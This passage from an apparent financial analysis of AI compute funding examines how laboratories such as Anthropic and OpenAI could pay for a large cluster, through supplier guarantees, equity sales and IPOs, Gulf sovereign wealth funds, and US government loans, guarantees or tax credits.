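The stronger objection is that one customer's failure would cause the supplier several losses. If Anthropic collapsed, Broadcom would lose the company it expects to be its largest computing customer in 2027. It could also lose up to $42 billion on the notes and $72 billion on the guarantees. The $114 billion total assumes that Anthropic has drawn every note and that the used chips are worth nothing, so the real loss should be smaller. But that total is about equal to the $115 billion of AI chip revenue that Broadcom projects for its 2027 financial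 year. Anthropic's failure would probably also lower the price of used TPUs just when Broadcom needed to sell them, by putting many on the market.

Van Nieuwerburgh similarly argues that, across the wider financial system, guarantees can protect each lender while concentrating the risk in a few companies. Bond investors seem to have noticed this risk. CNA reported that by December, Broadcom's bonds had a median spread of 123 basis points, the highest of five large chipmakers that Reuters examined.

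Through the October vehicle, lenders have already agreed to finance a purchase nearly as large as the model cluster's $65 billion of servers and networking. On the same terms, the cluster's $60.5 billion of server debt would need a guarantee of about $44 billion (this report's calculation), which very few chip companies could offer. If Broadcom provided it for Anthropic again, Broadcom's maximum exposure on guarantees would rise from $72 billion to $116 billion, and a single default could trigger all the guarantees.

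## Raising equity as an independent AI laboratory

An AI laboratory without a guarantor can still sell shares. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the laboratory xAI, raised about $400 billion this way in 2026, four times the price of the model cluster. Yet in December, OpenAI was still trying to complete a $20 billion round.

### Why a laboratory sells shares first

A lender gains nothing extra if a laboratory succeeds, so it has to charge every borrower for the ones that fail. For a one-year loan with nothing recovered after a default:

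interest rate needed = (1 + return wanted) / (1 − chance of default) − 1

A lender that wants an average return of 6% and sees a 10% chance of default has to charge 17.8% interest, close to the 17.5% yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds. A shareholder can take the same risk without receiving interest, because the shares might triple in value if the laboratory does well.

Borrowers also have to pay interest in cash from the start. A laboratory that loses money would pay that interest with its shareholders' money, so it needs to raise equity before it borrows.

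OpenAI has no credit rating from the main agencies (Exame, 2026). A good rating would reduce its interest rate. Without one, it cannot borrow from investment-grade funds, and other lenders will probably charge extra for having to judge the risk themselves. OpenAI still plans to borrow, but until it has a rating it will mostly depend on partners such as Oracle.

Anthropic may be one notch below investment grade. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blog post by thezvi, reports that the company's bonds are rated BB+ and its junior debt yields around 8.5%. A blog is a weak source for a credit rating, so a lender should check it. At 8.5%, $100 billion of debt would cost $2.5 billion a year more in interest than at 6%, the average for investment-grade technology bonds.

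### How valuation sets the price

Selling shares costs the existing owners part of the company, which is called dilution:

share of the company sold = money raised / (value before the sale + money raised)

| Value before the sale | Sold to raise $100 billion | Left to the original owners after four such sales |
|---|---|---|
| $1.25 trillion | 7.4% | 74% |
| $625 billion | 13.8% | 55% |

(All arithmetic. The last column assumes the same value before each sale.)

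Published valuations may or may not include the new money. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March included the $122 billion it was raising, so the new investors received 14.3% of the company. If $852 billion had been the company's value before the investment, they would have received 12.5%.

Amazon's stake in Anthropic shows how expensive it can be to raise money early. Amazon holds notes with $6.2 billion of principal that convert into 1.84 billion shares, or about $3.37 a share, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Those shares are about 10% of Anthropic if every promised share is counted. In November 2026, Anthropic raised almost 20 times as much money by selling less than 8% of the company.

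Founders can dilute their ownership without losing control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by a company the founders own, that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The founders can therefore keep selling shares without being outvoted on those matters, and outside shareholders can do little to stop them.

### The share sales of 2026

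| Company | Date | Amount | Valuation | Share of company sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March | $122B | $852B, including the new money | 14.3% |
| Anthropic | May | $65B | $965B, including the new money | 6.7% |
| SpaceX | June | $86.2B | $1.77T | about 5% |
| OpenAI | from September, unfinished on 1 December | up to $20B | $1.25T, before the new money | 1.6% |
| Anthropic | November | $119.5B | about $1.5T, counting all promised shares | 7.7% |

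(The last column is arithmetic. Anthropic's November amount includes shares sold by its founders, which the 7.7% leaves out.)

### OpenAI's unfinished round

In September, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Some investors objected to the price, and by 22 October OpenAI had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). It called the round an "opportunistic" bridge to an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange.

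On 30 October, the deadline for commitments, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had reduced its target to about $20 billion. Some investors had cut their commitments as AI stocks fell (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). Reports of how much OpenAI had raised by mid-November range from $11 billion (Nairametrics, 2026, *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option*) to $15 billion (CNBC, cited by Asianet Newsable). The round was still open on 1 December, and OpenAI had moved its IPO from 2026 to the first half of 2027.

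Some investors held back because they thought OpenAI's losses were too large for a valuation so close to Anthropic's. TechCentral.ie reports that others were annoyed when OpenAI presented its lower valuation as a benefit to them, and that advisers saw an unprecedented lack of interest from wealthy private clients. OpenAI replied that its annualised revenue had grown by more than 70% in the third quarter.

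Price explains part of the difficulty. Even at $1.25 trillion, investors would pay 47% more per share than in March, assuming OpenAI has issued few shares since. If OpenAI went back to $852 billion, raising $20 billion would mean selling 2.3% of the company instead of 1.6%. The difference is small, but the lower price would leave the March investors with no gain and could hurt the IPO. OpenAI may therefore have been able to raise the money, but at a lower price than it wanted to accept. In a $100 billion raise, the same price cut would increase the share sold from 7.4% to 10.5%.

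OpenAI also depends heavily on a few backers. Nvidia has provided about $30 billion and SoftBank about $65 billion. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX is expected to be one of the largest investors in the new round.

### Anthropic's IPO

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at an offer price of $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. Most press reports put the total raised at $107.3 billion, but the banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares. Anthropic (2026) gives the final total as $119.5 billion. Not all of it went to the company:

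| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total sales of shares | $119.5B |
| Shares sold by the founders | −$2.0B |
| Banks' fees on Anthropic's shares | −$0.6B |
| Cash to Anthropic, before other expenses | $117.0B |
| of which from seven suppliers and partners | $26.0B |
| of which from other investors | $91.0B |

(The founders' sales, the fees and the amounts after them are arithmetic. The fees assume the same discount on every share in the public offering. Figures may not add up because of rounding.)

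Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion of shares, AMD bought $2.5 billion, and Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft bought $1 billion each. TSMC Partners, part of the chip manufacturer TSMC, bought $0.5 billion. All seven paid the same price as the public, but their shares carry no voting rights.

These purchases brought in cash, not cloud credits or chips, although Anthropic will pay much of it back to the same companies for computing. Little of the investment was unexpected. Google exercised an existing option, and AMD met part of a commitment it had made in July. Cape Fear Advisors links Nvidia's purchase to a 2025 agreement. If that is right, at most $3.5 billion of the $26 billion was newly promised.

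Anthropic's other supplier funding is less flexible. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom's $42 billion of notes can only pay the rent on chips, and that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Interest on Broadcom's notes is added to the debt rather than paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion at once and converted none of it, it would owe about $65 billion after five years (arithmetic). A lender should not count Broadcom's or Google's funding as cash that Anthropic could put into a new cluster.

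The $1.5 trillion valuation includes shares that Anthropic has promised to employees, Amazon and others but has not yet issued. At the offer price, the issued shares alone were worth about $1.1 trillion, and the shares sold in November made up 10.6% of them. Private valuations usually include promised shares, so $1.5 trillion is probably the better figure to compare with OpenAI's $1.25 trillion.

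### Losses and cash

OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, compared with a loss of $567 million at Anthropic. Both figures include the cost of paying employees in shares, which uses no cash. Before such costs, Anthropic was probably profitable. Bloomberg put its adjusted operating profit for the third quarter at about $1.8 billion, a margin of 11%.

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, $72.4 billion of it came from convertible notes and similar instruments. As Anthropic's valuation rises, the shares that noteholders can claim become more valuable, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss. Anthropic's operating loss for the same six months was $693 million.

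Anthropic has used cash far more slowly than OpenAI. By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. It had used $9.4 billion in total. OpenAI uses billions of dollars a month and forecasts a $278 billion shortfall from 2026 to 2030, an average of about $56 billion a year. At that rate, $20 billion would last a little over four months.

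TechCentral.ie overstates the gap when it says that OpenAI lost more in one quarter than Anthropic has since it was founded. OpenAI's quarterly loss does exceed the cash Anthropic has used in that time, but Anthropic's accumulated losses are about $20 billion even without the revaluations, based on the figures in thezvi's post.

OpenAI's valuation was also higher relative to its revenue than Anthropic's. At $1.25 trillion, OpenAI was worth about 36 times the $35 billion of revenue it expects in 2026. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about 30 times its 2026 revenue, if its fourth-quarter revenue only matches its third (our calculation). OpenAI forecasts that its revenue will triple in 2027, which would justify a higher multiple, but investors have to trust that forecast.

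Anthropic cannot spend all its cash on new projects. Adding the November proceeds to its June balance gives about $249 billion, ignoring what it earned or spent in between. But it has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. About $70.7 billion of that is due in the year to September 2027 (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*), and around half the total is due by the end of 2030 (Mint, *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*). Its cash would cover the first year's payments more than three times over, but only about 55% of those due through 2030. Customers or investors will have to provide the rest, as well as the money to run the company.

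### SpaceX

SpaceX's IPO in June raised $75 billion, or $86.2 billion including the banks' option to buy additional shares, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO Round*. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* puts SpaceX's valuation at $1.765 trillion.

The new equity from SpaceX's listing gave lenders more protection against losses, which probably helped the company borrow. SpaceX raised about $155 billion in six months, including a $25 billion bond sale in June and the $44 billion Saturn financing in November.

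An independent laboratory would find this hard to copy. SpaceX has income from rockets and satellites as well as AI, so its lenders don't depend entirely on xAI's success. But SpaceX also has to pay for those other businesses, so xAI can't count on the whole $86.2 billion.

### How often investors could do it again

These sales are huge compared with the usual markets for new shares. IPOs worldwide raised roughly $120 billion in 2024 and $450 billion in 2021, an exceptionally busy year, according to the accounting firm EY. Anthropic's public offering equaled more than three-quarters of the 2024 total. Venture investors put roughly $314 billion into startups worldwide in 2024, according to the data company Crunchbase, and OpenAI's March round equaled 39% of that.

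Ordinary IPO and venture investors could not support several such sales every year. The laboratories also need money from suppliers, sovereign funds and the large funds that own shares in companies such as Alphabet, which announced an $84.75 billion share sale in June. Those investors have far more money, but they can easily buy another technology stock instead.

Anthropic's IPO is good evidence that investors will buy. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that demand reached nearly seven times the number of shares on offer. As with Oracle's bonds, real demand was probably lower, and some investors were already offering part of their allocation to others. But Anthropic had also raised $65 billion in May, so it completed two very large sales in six months. The IPO also took place in a weak market, with the Nasdaq down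 more than 11% since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

Still, a company can hold only one IPO. Index funds have to buy a large company's shares when it joins their index, and a later sale would not have that demand. The suppliers' $26 billion of shares are not subject to a lock-up (a period when the owner may not sell), so they could compete with any new shares Anthropic offers. Although Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day, its valuation had slipped to about $1.4 trillion by 1 December, which suggests they were trading below the offer price.

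OpenAI's difficulties suggest that AI laboratories may struggle to raise equity when they compete for the same money. OpenAI wanted to finish its round before Anthropic's IPO because the two companies rely on similar investors. One laboratory could probably raise $100 billion every year or two while its revenue is growing quickly and markets are calm. It seems much less likely that two or three could each raise that much every year, and a fall in AI stocks could stop all of them at once.

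If lenders provided most of the money on the weak tenant's terms used earlier, the model cluster's SPVs would need $33.4 billion of equity. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a laboratory could raise that by selling 2.6% of itself, or 5.1% at half the valuation (arithmetic). Anthropic could pay it from cash, but would then have less for the contracts it has already signed. OpenAI's $20 billion round would fall $13.4 billion short, even if OpenAI spent none of it on its losses.

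## Taking money from Gulf sovereign funds

An investor group from the United Arab Emirates will probably put the most money into OpenAI's unfinished funding round. TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方* reports that the group has promised billions of dollars, while SoftBank and the investment firm Coatue were each discussing a few hundred million.

A sovereign wealth fund invests a government's surpluses to earn a return (Roll 2026, *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Foreign Policy*). The Gulf's surpluses come from oil and gas, and until the 1990s its governments put most of them into safe assets such as US government bonds. The Saudi, Qatari and Emirati funds have since bought large stakes in companies, while Kuwait's fund still mainly holds a portfolio of securities. These funds have no depositors to repay and can usually wait many years for a return, so they are better suited than most investors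 to hold equity in a cluster.

### Assets and yearly investment

The largest funds of the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait hold about $5 trillion in assets, according to Semafor's *War or peace, Gulf wealth funds keep investing*. Nearly all of it is already invested in shares, bonds, property and companies, so a fund that wants to spend more than its income has to sell some of those assets.

The table's investment figures come from Khaleej Times' *UAE’s Mubadala leads as Mena SWFs spend Dh374 billion despite US-Iran war* (2026). The asset figures come from AGSI's *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2026), MEED Mashreq Industry Insight's *Beyond oil*, Universal Asset Owners' *Sovereign Wealth Funds* and EnterpriseAM. The AI figures come from Communicate Online's *Gulf sovereign funds expand digital reach*.

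| Fund | Assets | Invested, January–September 2026 | Yearly pace, share of assets | AI and digital investment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) | $1.1T | $12.2B | 1.5% | — |
| Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia | $941B | $14.0B | 2.0% | — |
| Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | about $580B | $10.3B | 2.4% | $4.0B |
| Mubadala, Abu Dhabi | $330B | $26.2B | 10.6% | $12.9B |
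| L'imad, Abu Dhabi | about $300B | $10.8B | 4.8% | — |
| Kuwait Investment Authority (KIA) | up to $1.2T | — | — | $6.0B |

(The yearly pace is arithmetic. Kuwait's $1.2 trillion covers all its state investors. Dashes mark figures that these sources do not give.)

State investors across the Middle East and North Africa put $102 billion into new deals in those nine months. At that pace they would invest $136 billion in the year, or about 2% of the $6.1 trillion that the region's sovereign funds manage. Eurasia Review's *The Gulf's Two-Track Strategy* estimates that technology, including AI, received $30.6 billion of the $102 billion. At the same pace, that is about $41 billion a year, which is a better guide than total assets to what the funds could put into a cluster.

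These totals cover disclosed direct deals. Sovereign funds hold most of their other assets in listed shares and passive portfolios, according to IFSWF's *Concentration and Convergence* (2026). ADIA presumably owns shares in Alphabet and Amazon and so already pays for data centres indirectly, but it does not decide which ones those companies build.

### Shares in the laboratories

MGX makes most of Abu Dhabi's best-known AI investments. Mubadala and the Emirati AI company G42 founded it in 2024, and Mubadala's total in the table includes MGX's deals. In 2026, MGX co-led funding rounds of $122 billion for OpenAI and $30 billion for Anthropic, and joined rounds of $65 billion for Anthropic and $20 billion for xAI. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX also bought shares in Anthropic's IPO.

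MGX has not said how much it put into each round. Its gain on Anthropic was about $20 billion on the first day of trading, but it has not sold the shares.

The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026) reports that investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe contributed to MGX's first fund, so MGX can invest more than Abu Dhabi alone provides. But the fund had already invested in 14 companies by July. NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund* says MGX plans to spend around $10 billion a year. MGX may also sell some holdings, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026* (2026), but this would be to return cash to its investors early, not to pay for data centres.

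Qatar and Saudi Arabia have also invested in AI labs. Anthropic named QIA among the investors in its $13 billion round of September 2025 but did not give the size of QIA's stake. Humain, an AI company that PIF owns, put $3 billion into xAI in February 2026, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). That was 15% of the round.

A laboratory can spend money from Gulf sovereign funds on whatever it needs, including losses and existing contracts. A lender to a new cluster should count this money toward the cluster's funding only if the laboratory commits it to that cluster.

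### Buying data centres

BlackRock, Microsoft and MGX formed a partnership in September 2024 to invest in data centres and power. They aimed to raise $30 billion of equity and invest up to $100 billion, including borrowed money. In October 2025, the partnership, MGX and a BlackRock infrastructure business agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. They have completed the purchase and committed another $5 billion to expanding the company.

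Aligned was already running data centres, so the $40 billion mostly changed who owned them. The new $5 billion adds capacity. If all of it is equity and Aligned borrows as much per dollar of equity as the partnership, it could pay for about $17 billion of construction. At the model cluster's $15 billion per gigawatt for buildings and power, that would build about 1.1 GW, not counting chips, or half of what the model cluster needs.

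WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's second board meeting of 2026* (2026) gives a much larger figure of more than 8 GW, the contracted capacity that MGX's portfolio companies expected to have by the end of the year. Some of the data centres included in that figure are presumably still unfinished.

### Clusters in the Gulf

The UAE is building a campus near Abu Dhabi that could eventually hold 5 GW of data centres. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The rest is still only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

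The first 200 MW were due in 2026. In August, the builder, Khazna, had enclosed two 100 MW buildings and expected to hand over capacity before the end of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). In late October, The National reported that it was still unclear how far the work had progressed. The full 200 MW would be less than a tenth the size of the model cluster.

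The UAE's AI minister has said the campus will cost more than $30 billion (Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). Spread over 5 GW, that would be $6 billion per gigawatt, far too little even for buildings without chips. The $30 billion figure is close to the usual price of one fully equipped gigawatt, so the minister probably meant the first phase. At the model cluster's price, all 5 GW would cost about $217 billion (arithmetic).

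Gulf banks also lend to these projects. EnterpriseAM reports that two local banks, First Abu Dhabi Bank and ADCB, backed a ten-year, $2.6 billion loan to Khazna in 2025. That sum is useful for buildings but small compared with the cost of chips.

Public evidence suggests that Saudi Arabia is less far along. Humain said in 2025 that it planned 1.9 GW of data centres by 2030, starting with sites in Riyadh and Dammam. A lender should treat that as an ambition, like OpenAI's 30 GW, until Humain shows how much capacity is running.

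### Terms on both sides

Building a cluster in the Gulf requires US government permission as well as money, because American companies need a licence to export advanced AI chips there. In November 2025, the US Department of Commerce approved exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to G42 and the same number to Humain, provided both companies met security and reporting requirements. At $4 million for a rack of 72 chips, each allocation would cost about $2 billion, while the model cluster needs $65 billion of hardware. The first chips had reached the UAE by May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026).

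Under the agreement announced in May 2025, the UAE also had to promise to build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. If Emirati investors paid the full cost in both countries, each gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would commit them to about $87 billion at the model cluster's price, but they can share the cost with lenders and partners. This condition helps anyone financing a cluster in the United States, because it gives the UAE a reason to invest there that does not depend on the return.

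The UAE's ambassador to Washington puts the country's total commitment to the United States at $1.4 trillion over ten years. That averages $140 billion a year, more than all the region's state investors are on course to put into new deals worldwide in 2026. Either the pledge includes other kinds of spending or the UAE is unlikely to meet it, so a cluster's builder cannot treat the full $1.4 trillion as available funding.

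In return for their money, Gulf governments want computing capacity in their own countries and a close relationship with the laboratories. Dina reported that OpenAI was negotiating for more computing capacity in the UAE while raising its latest round. In early November, Sam Altman signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi, including one with Mubadala (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). Days later, OpenAI received the first part of the round's funding, with MGX among the investors, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. The timing does not prove that the investment depended on the agreements, but an investor that is also a customer and a landlord has more ways to pressure a laboratory than one that only owns shares.

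### The objection about authoritarian leverage

Critics fear that this money gives authoritarian governments influence over a powerful technology. Roll finds that the funds are mostly not direct instruments of foreign policy, but that some of the people who manage them also help run the state. MGX, for example, is set up as a private investment firm, but its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. Roll, who writes mainly about Europe, warns that such investments could allow sensitive technology to reach China or Russia, or help Gulf rulers with surveillance and repression.

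Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded much of this in a July 2025 memo to staff that Wired published. He expected the investment to enrich authoritarian leaders, and warned that the prospect of money in later rounds could give them soft power over the company. He still favoured taking the money because he thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without it. As a safeguard, he would accept only purely financial investments. He continued to oppose large training clusters in the Middle East because a government could use physical control of the technology for military advantage.

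OpenAI has been willing to go further. It presents Stargate UAE as part of a programme to spread what it calls democratic AI, in coordination with the US government. That is a reasonable response to the worry that Gulf states would otherwise buy Chinese systems, but a weaker one to concerns about who controls the data centre.

Amodei's distinction seems right to me, but it protects a laboratory only while the laboratory can manage without more money from the investor. MGX cannot outvote Anthropic's founders on general matters, but it could decline to invest again when Anthropic had a payment due on a computing contract. Semafor points out that Gulf funds also depend on the American laboratories, since they have no comparable ones to invest in elsewhere. A fund that provides a tenth of a round therefore has limited leverage, but one that provided half the equity in a cluster would be much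 harder to replace.

### War, oil income and domestic budgets

The war with Iran, which began in late February 2026, reduced the Gulf's income and increased its governments' expenses. Iran's effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz trapped much of the region's oil, so exporters could not fully benefit from any rise in price. In the spring, the World Bank cut its forecast for Gulf growth in 2026 to 1.3%, compared with 4.4% in 2025, and expected the economies of Kuwait and Qatar to shrink by more than 5%.

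The funds kept investing anyway. Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026) reports a record 108 deals in the first half of the year, worth $53.9 billion. Almost half the money went to the United States. *Gulf sovereign funds ramp up US bets* (Martin, 2026) puts the seven largest Gulf funds' investment in 2025 at $119 billion, but $29 billion of that was PIF's purchase of the video-game company Electronic Arts.

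The funds differ in how much they will be able to invest. Kuwait reported a budget deficit of $23.1 billion by the end of March, a month into the war, and may withdraw money from KIA. Qatar's deficit reached $5.8 billion by the end of June and could lead it to draw on QIA for the first time. Saudi Arabia was already running deficits before the war. PIF had about three-quarters of its assets at home in 2023, and its new strategy again emphasises the local economy. The National's *No slowdown in Gulf sovereign investments amid Iran war* (2026) also identifies PIF and ADIA as the two funds that prefer emerging markets to the United States.

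Abu Dhabi is in the strongest position. TRENDS MENA reports that the UAE should run a budget surplus for the next two years, and Abu Dhabi's three funds made almost half of the region's state investments in the first nine months of 2026.

The war has done more damage to the case for building in the Gulf. In March, Iranian strikes damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE, and in April the Iranian military named Stargate as a target in a video. The UAE is now redesigning the 5 GW campus as a network of smaller sites, some of them underground, with air defences and duplicate power and cooling. These changes raise the cost, and splitting a cluster can slow training. A lender would also need war insurance or a government willing to cover the loss.

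### A share of the model cluster

The Gulf's funds could not pay for the whole model cluster, but they could provide much of its equity. The table compares the funding the cluster needs over two years of construction with the $41 billion a year that the region's state investors now put into technology.

| What the funds pay for | Total | Per year | Share of yearly technology investment |
|---|---|---|---|
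| Equity, strong tenant | $8.3B | $4.2B | 10% |
| Equity, weak tenant | $33.4B | $16.7B | 41% |
| Whole cluster | $100B | $50B | 122% |

(All arithmetic, using the equity needs calculated earlier for the two SPVs.)

MGX could cover a cluster's equity with less than one year of its planned spending if the tenant's credit is strong, but would need more than three years' spending if it is weak. Other funds could join, but they also want stakes in AI labs, and most will not put 41% of their technology money into one site.

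Gulf sovereign funds could reasonably be expected to invest $10 billion to $15 billion in one cluster every two years. That is 10% to 15% of the model cluster's cost, and the upper figure would cover 45% of the weak tenant's equity. It would take up to 18% of the region's technology investment, leaving money for the laboratories' next funding rounds. If domestic needs forced Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait to stop investing, Abu Dhabi would have to fund the stake alone. At $15 billion, that would take nearly 40% of what its funds probably spend on technology in two years, which it could perhaps do once but not for every new cluster.

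## Asking a government for guarantees, loans or tax relief

If Gulf funds provide 10% to 15% of the model cluster's cost, its owner will have to borrow most of the rest. A government can make that borrowing cheaper or replace some of it with public money. OpenAI has asked the US government for several kinds of help since 2025. The Trump administration has ruled out a financial backstop for AI companies, but it has helped them in other ways, mainly with land, power and lighter regulation.

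### What each form of support is worth

In a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay the lender if the borrower defaults. If a guarantee lowered the model cluster's cost of capital from 11% to 7%, the owner's annual capital charge would fall by about $2.8 billion.

A guarantee also lets the owner borrow more. If lenders treated the weak tenant described earlier like the strong one because of it, the equity needed would fall from $33.4 billion to $8.3 billion.

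The risk of default moves to the taxpayer:

expected cost to the taxpayer = chance of default × (debt still owed − resale value of the assets)

If the owner borrowed the whole $100 billion at 7% and repaid it through the annual capital charge, it would still owe about $79 billion after two years. If it defaulted then, and the chips and buildings sold for half that sum, taxpayers would pay about $40 billion, equal to 14 years of the owner's savings from the guarantee. A 10% chance of this outcome has an expected cost of $4 billion. The government could charge a fee for the guarantee, but covering the full risk this way would cancel much of the saving.

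| Form of support | Yearly saving for an owner that would otherwise pay 11% | What the taxpayer gives up or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee | $2.8B | the unpaid debt after a default |
| Direct loan at 5.1% | $4.1B | the same |
| 35% tax credit on the whole cluster | $6.9B | $35B, whatever happens |
| Faster depreciation of servers | $0.6B | tax arrives later |
| Purchase commitment | none directly, but borrowing is easier | the price of the computing |
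| Equity stake | no fixed payments on that money | the stake, in return for a share of profits |
| Public ownership | not applicable | the full $100B |

(All arithmetic. The loan covers the whole cost, at roughly the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds in November 2026.)

The tax credit is worth more than twice as much as the guarantee, and the government pays for it even if the cluster succeeds. A credit covering only the $35 billion of buildings and power would save the owner about $1.5 billion a year.

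Faster depreciation lets a company pay tax later but doesn't reduce the total. A 2025 US tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment in the first year. At the 21% federal rate, deducting $65 billion of servers saves $13.7 billion of tax. Getting that saving at once, instead of in five equal yearly parts, is worth about $2.5 billion to an owner with an 11% cost of capital. The deduction helps a hyperscaler much more than a loss-making laboratory, which has no tax bill to reduce.

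### The backstop episode of November 2025

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote to the White House science office to ask for a wider Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit (Lehane, 2025). According to SiliconANGLE (2025), this tax credit refunds 35% of the cost of chip factories and of plants that make chipmaking equipment. OpenAI wanted it to cover AI data centres, server production and grid equipment too. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) indicates that this would require an act of Congress.

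Few people noticed the letter until OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke at a Wall Street Journal event on 5 November. Egypt Independent quotes her as saying that a government guarantee would "really drop the cost of the financing" and increase the loan-to-value, the share of an asset's cost that lenders will cover. These are the two benefits worked out above. AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) reports that she linked the need for a backstop to the uncertain lifespan of AI data centres, which is the lenders' main worry.

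Friar soon retracted the remark on LinkedIn, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point". The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not have or want guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025).

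David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout because the country had at least five major developers and others would take the place of any that failed, WMBD Radio reports. On 7 November, administration officials told Bloomberg they were not considering a backstop (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025). Altman repeated the tax-credit request the same day, according to Business Day (2025).

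Critics doubted that OpenAI had changed its mind. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren said OpenAI had asked for loan guarantees that could support its commercial data centres. Her claim goes further than the October letter, which requested guarantees for manufacturers of things such as transformers and electrical steel. But OpenAI had also written to the White House in March 2025, and *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026), from Warren's office, quotes that letter as advocating tax credits, loans and "other vehicles" for companies building AI infrastructure. Altman's denial was therefore accurate about guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres, but OpenAI had been asking for public money in other forms.

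### What Washington has offered since

In May 2026, OpenAI made a different argument when Lehane (2026) urged congressional leaders to secure "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres and power for running advanced models on national security work. He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of oil.

If the government rented this capacity from private owners, its contracts would work like the take-or-pay contracts described earlier. Owners could borrow against rent from a tenant that is very unlikely to default, and the public would get computing for its money. The letter cites a New York Times report that the White House had approved $9 billion for spy agencies to catch up on AI. That amount would rent the model cluster for about half a year (arithmetic).

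The government has been keener to own shares. In August 2025, it took almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* reports that $5.7 billion of this came from grants Intel had already won but not yet received. The stake was worth $36 billion by April 2026, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*.

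Intel's shareholders had little say in the government's decision to take a stake in the company. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) cites board papers in which a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel not to think it was negotiating. Congress had intended the grants to leave Intel's ownership unchanged. Investors in a cluster that receives public money should therefore allow for the possibility that the government later asks for a stake in the cluster.

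A government can own shares in a company without paying for any chips. President Trump said in November 2026 that he might seek a stake in Nvidia. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that Nvidia does not need government aid, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). If the government bought existing shares, the money would go to the sellers. Altman reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of OpenAI for a public fund, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, that would be a $62.5 billion gift from OpenAI's shareholders and would raise no money for data centres. A Senate bill from Bernie Sanders would give the government 50% ownership of AI companies. Ma (2026) reports that Sacks opposed it, while Trump hinted that he favoured the government taking stakes.

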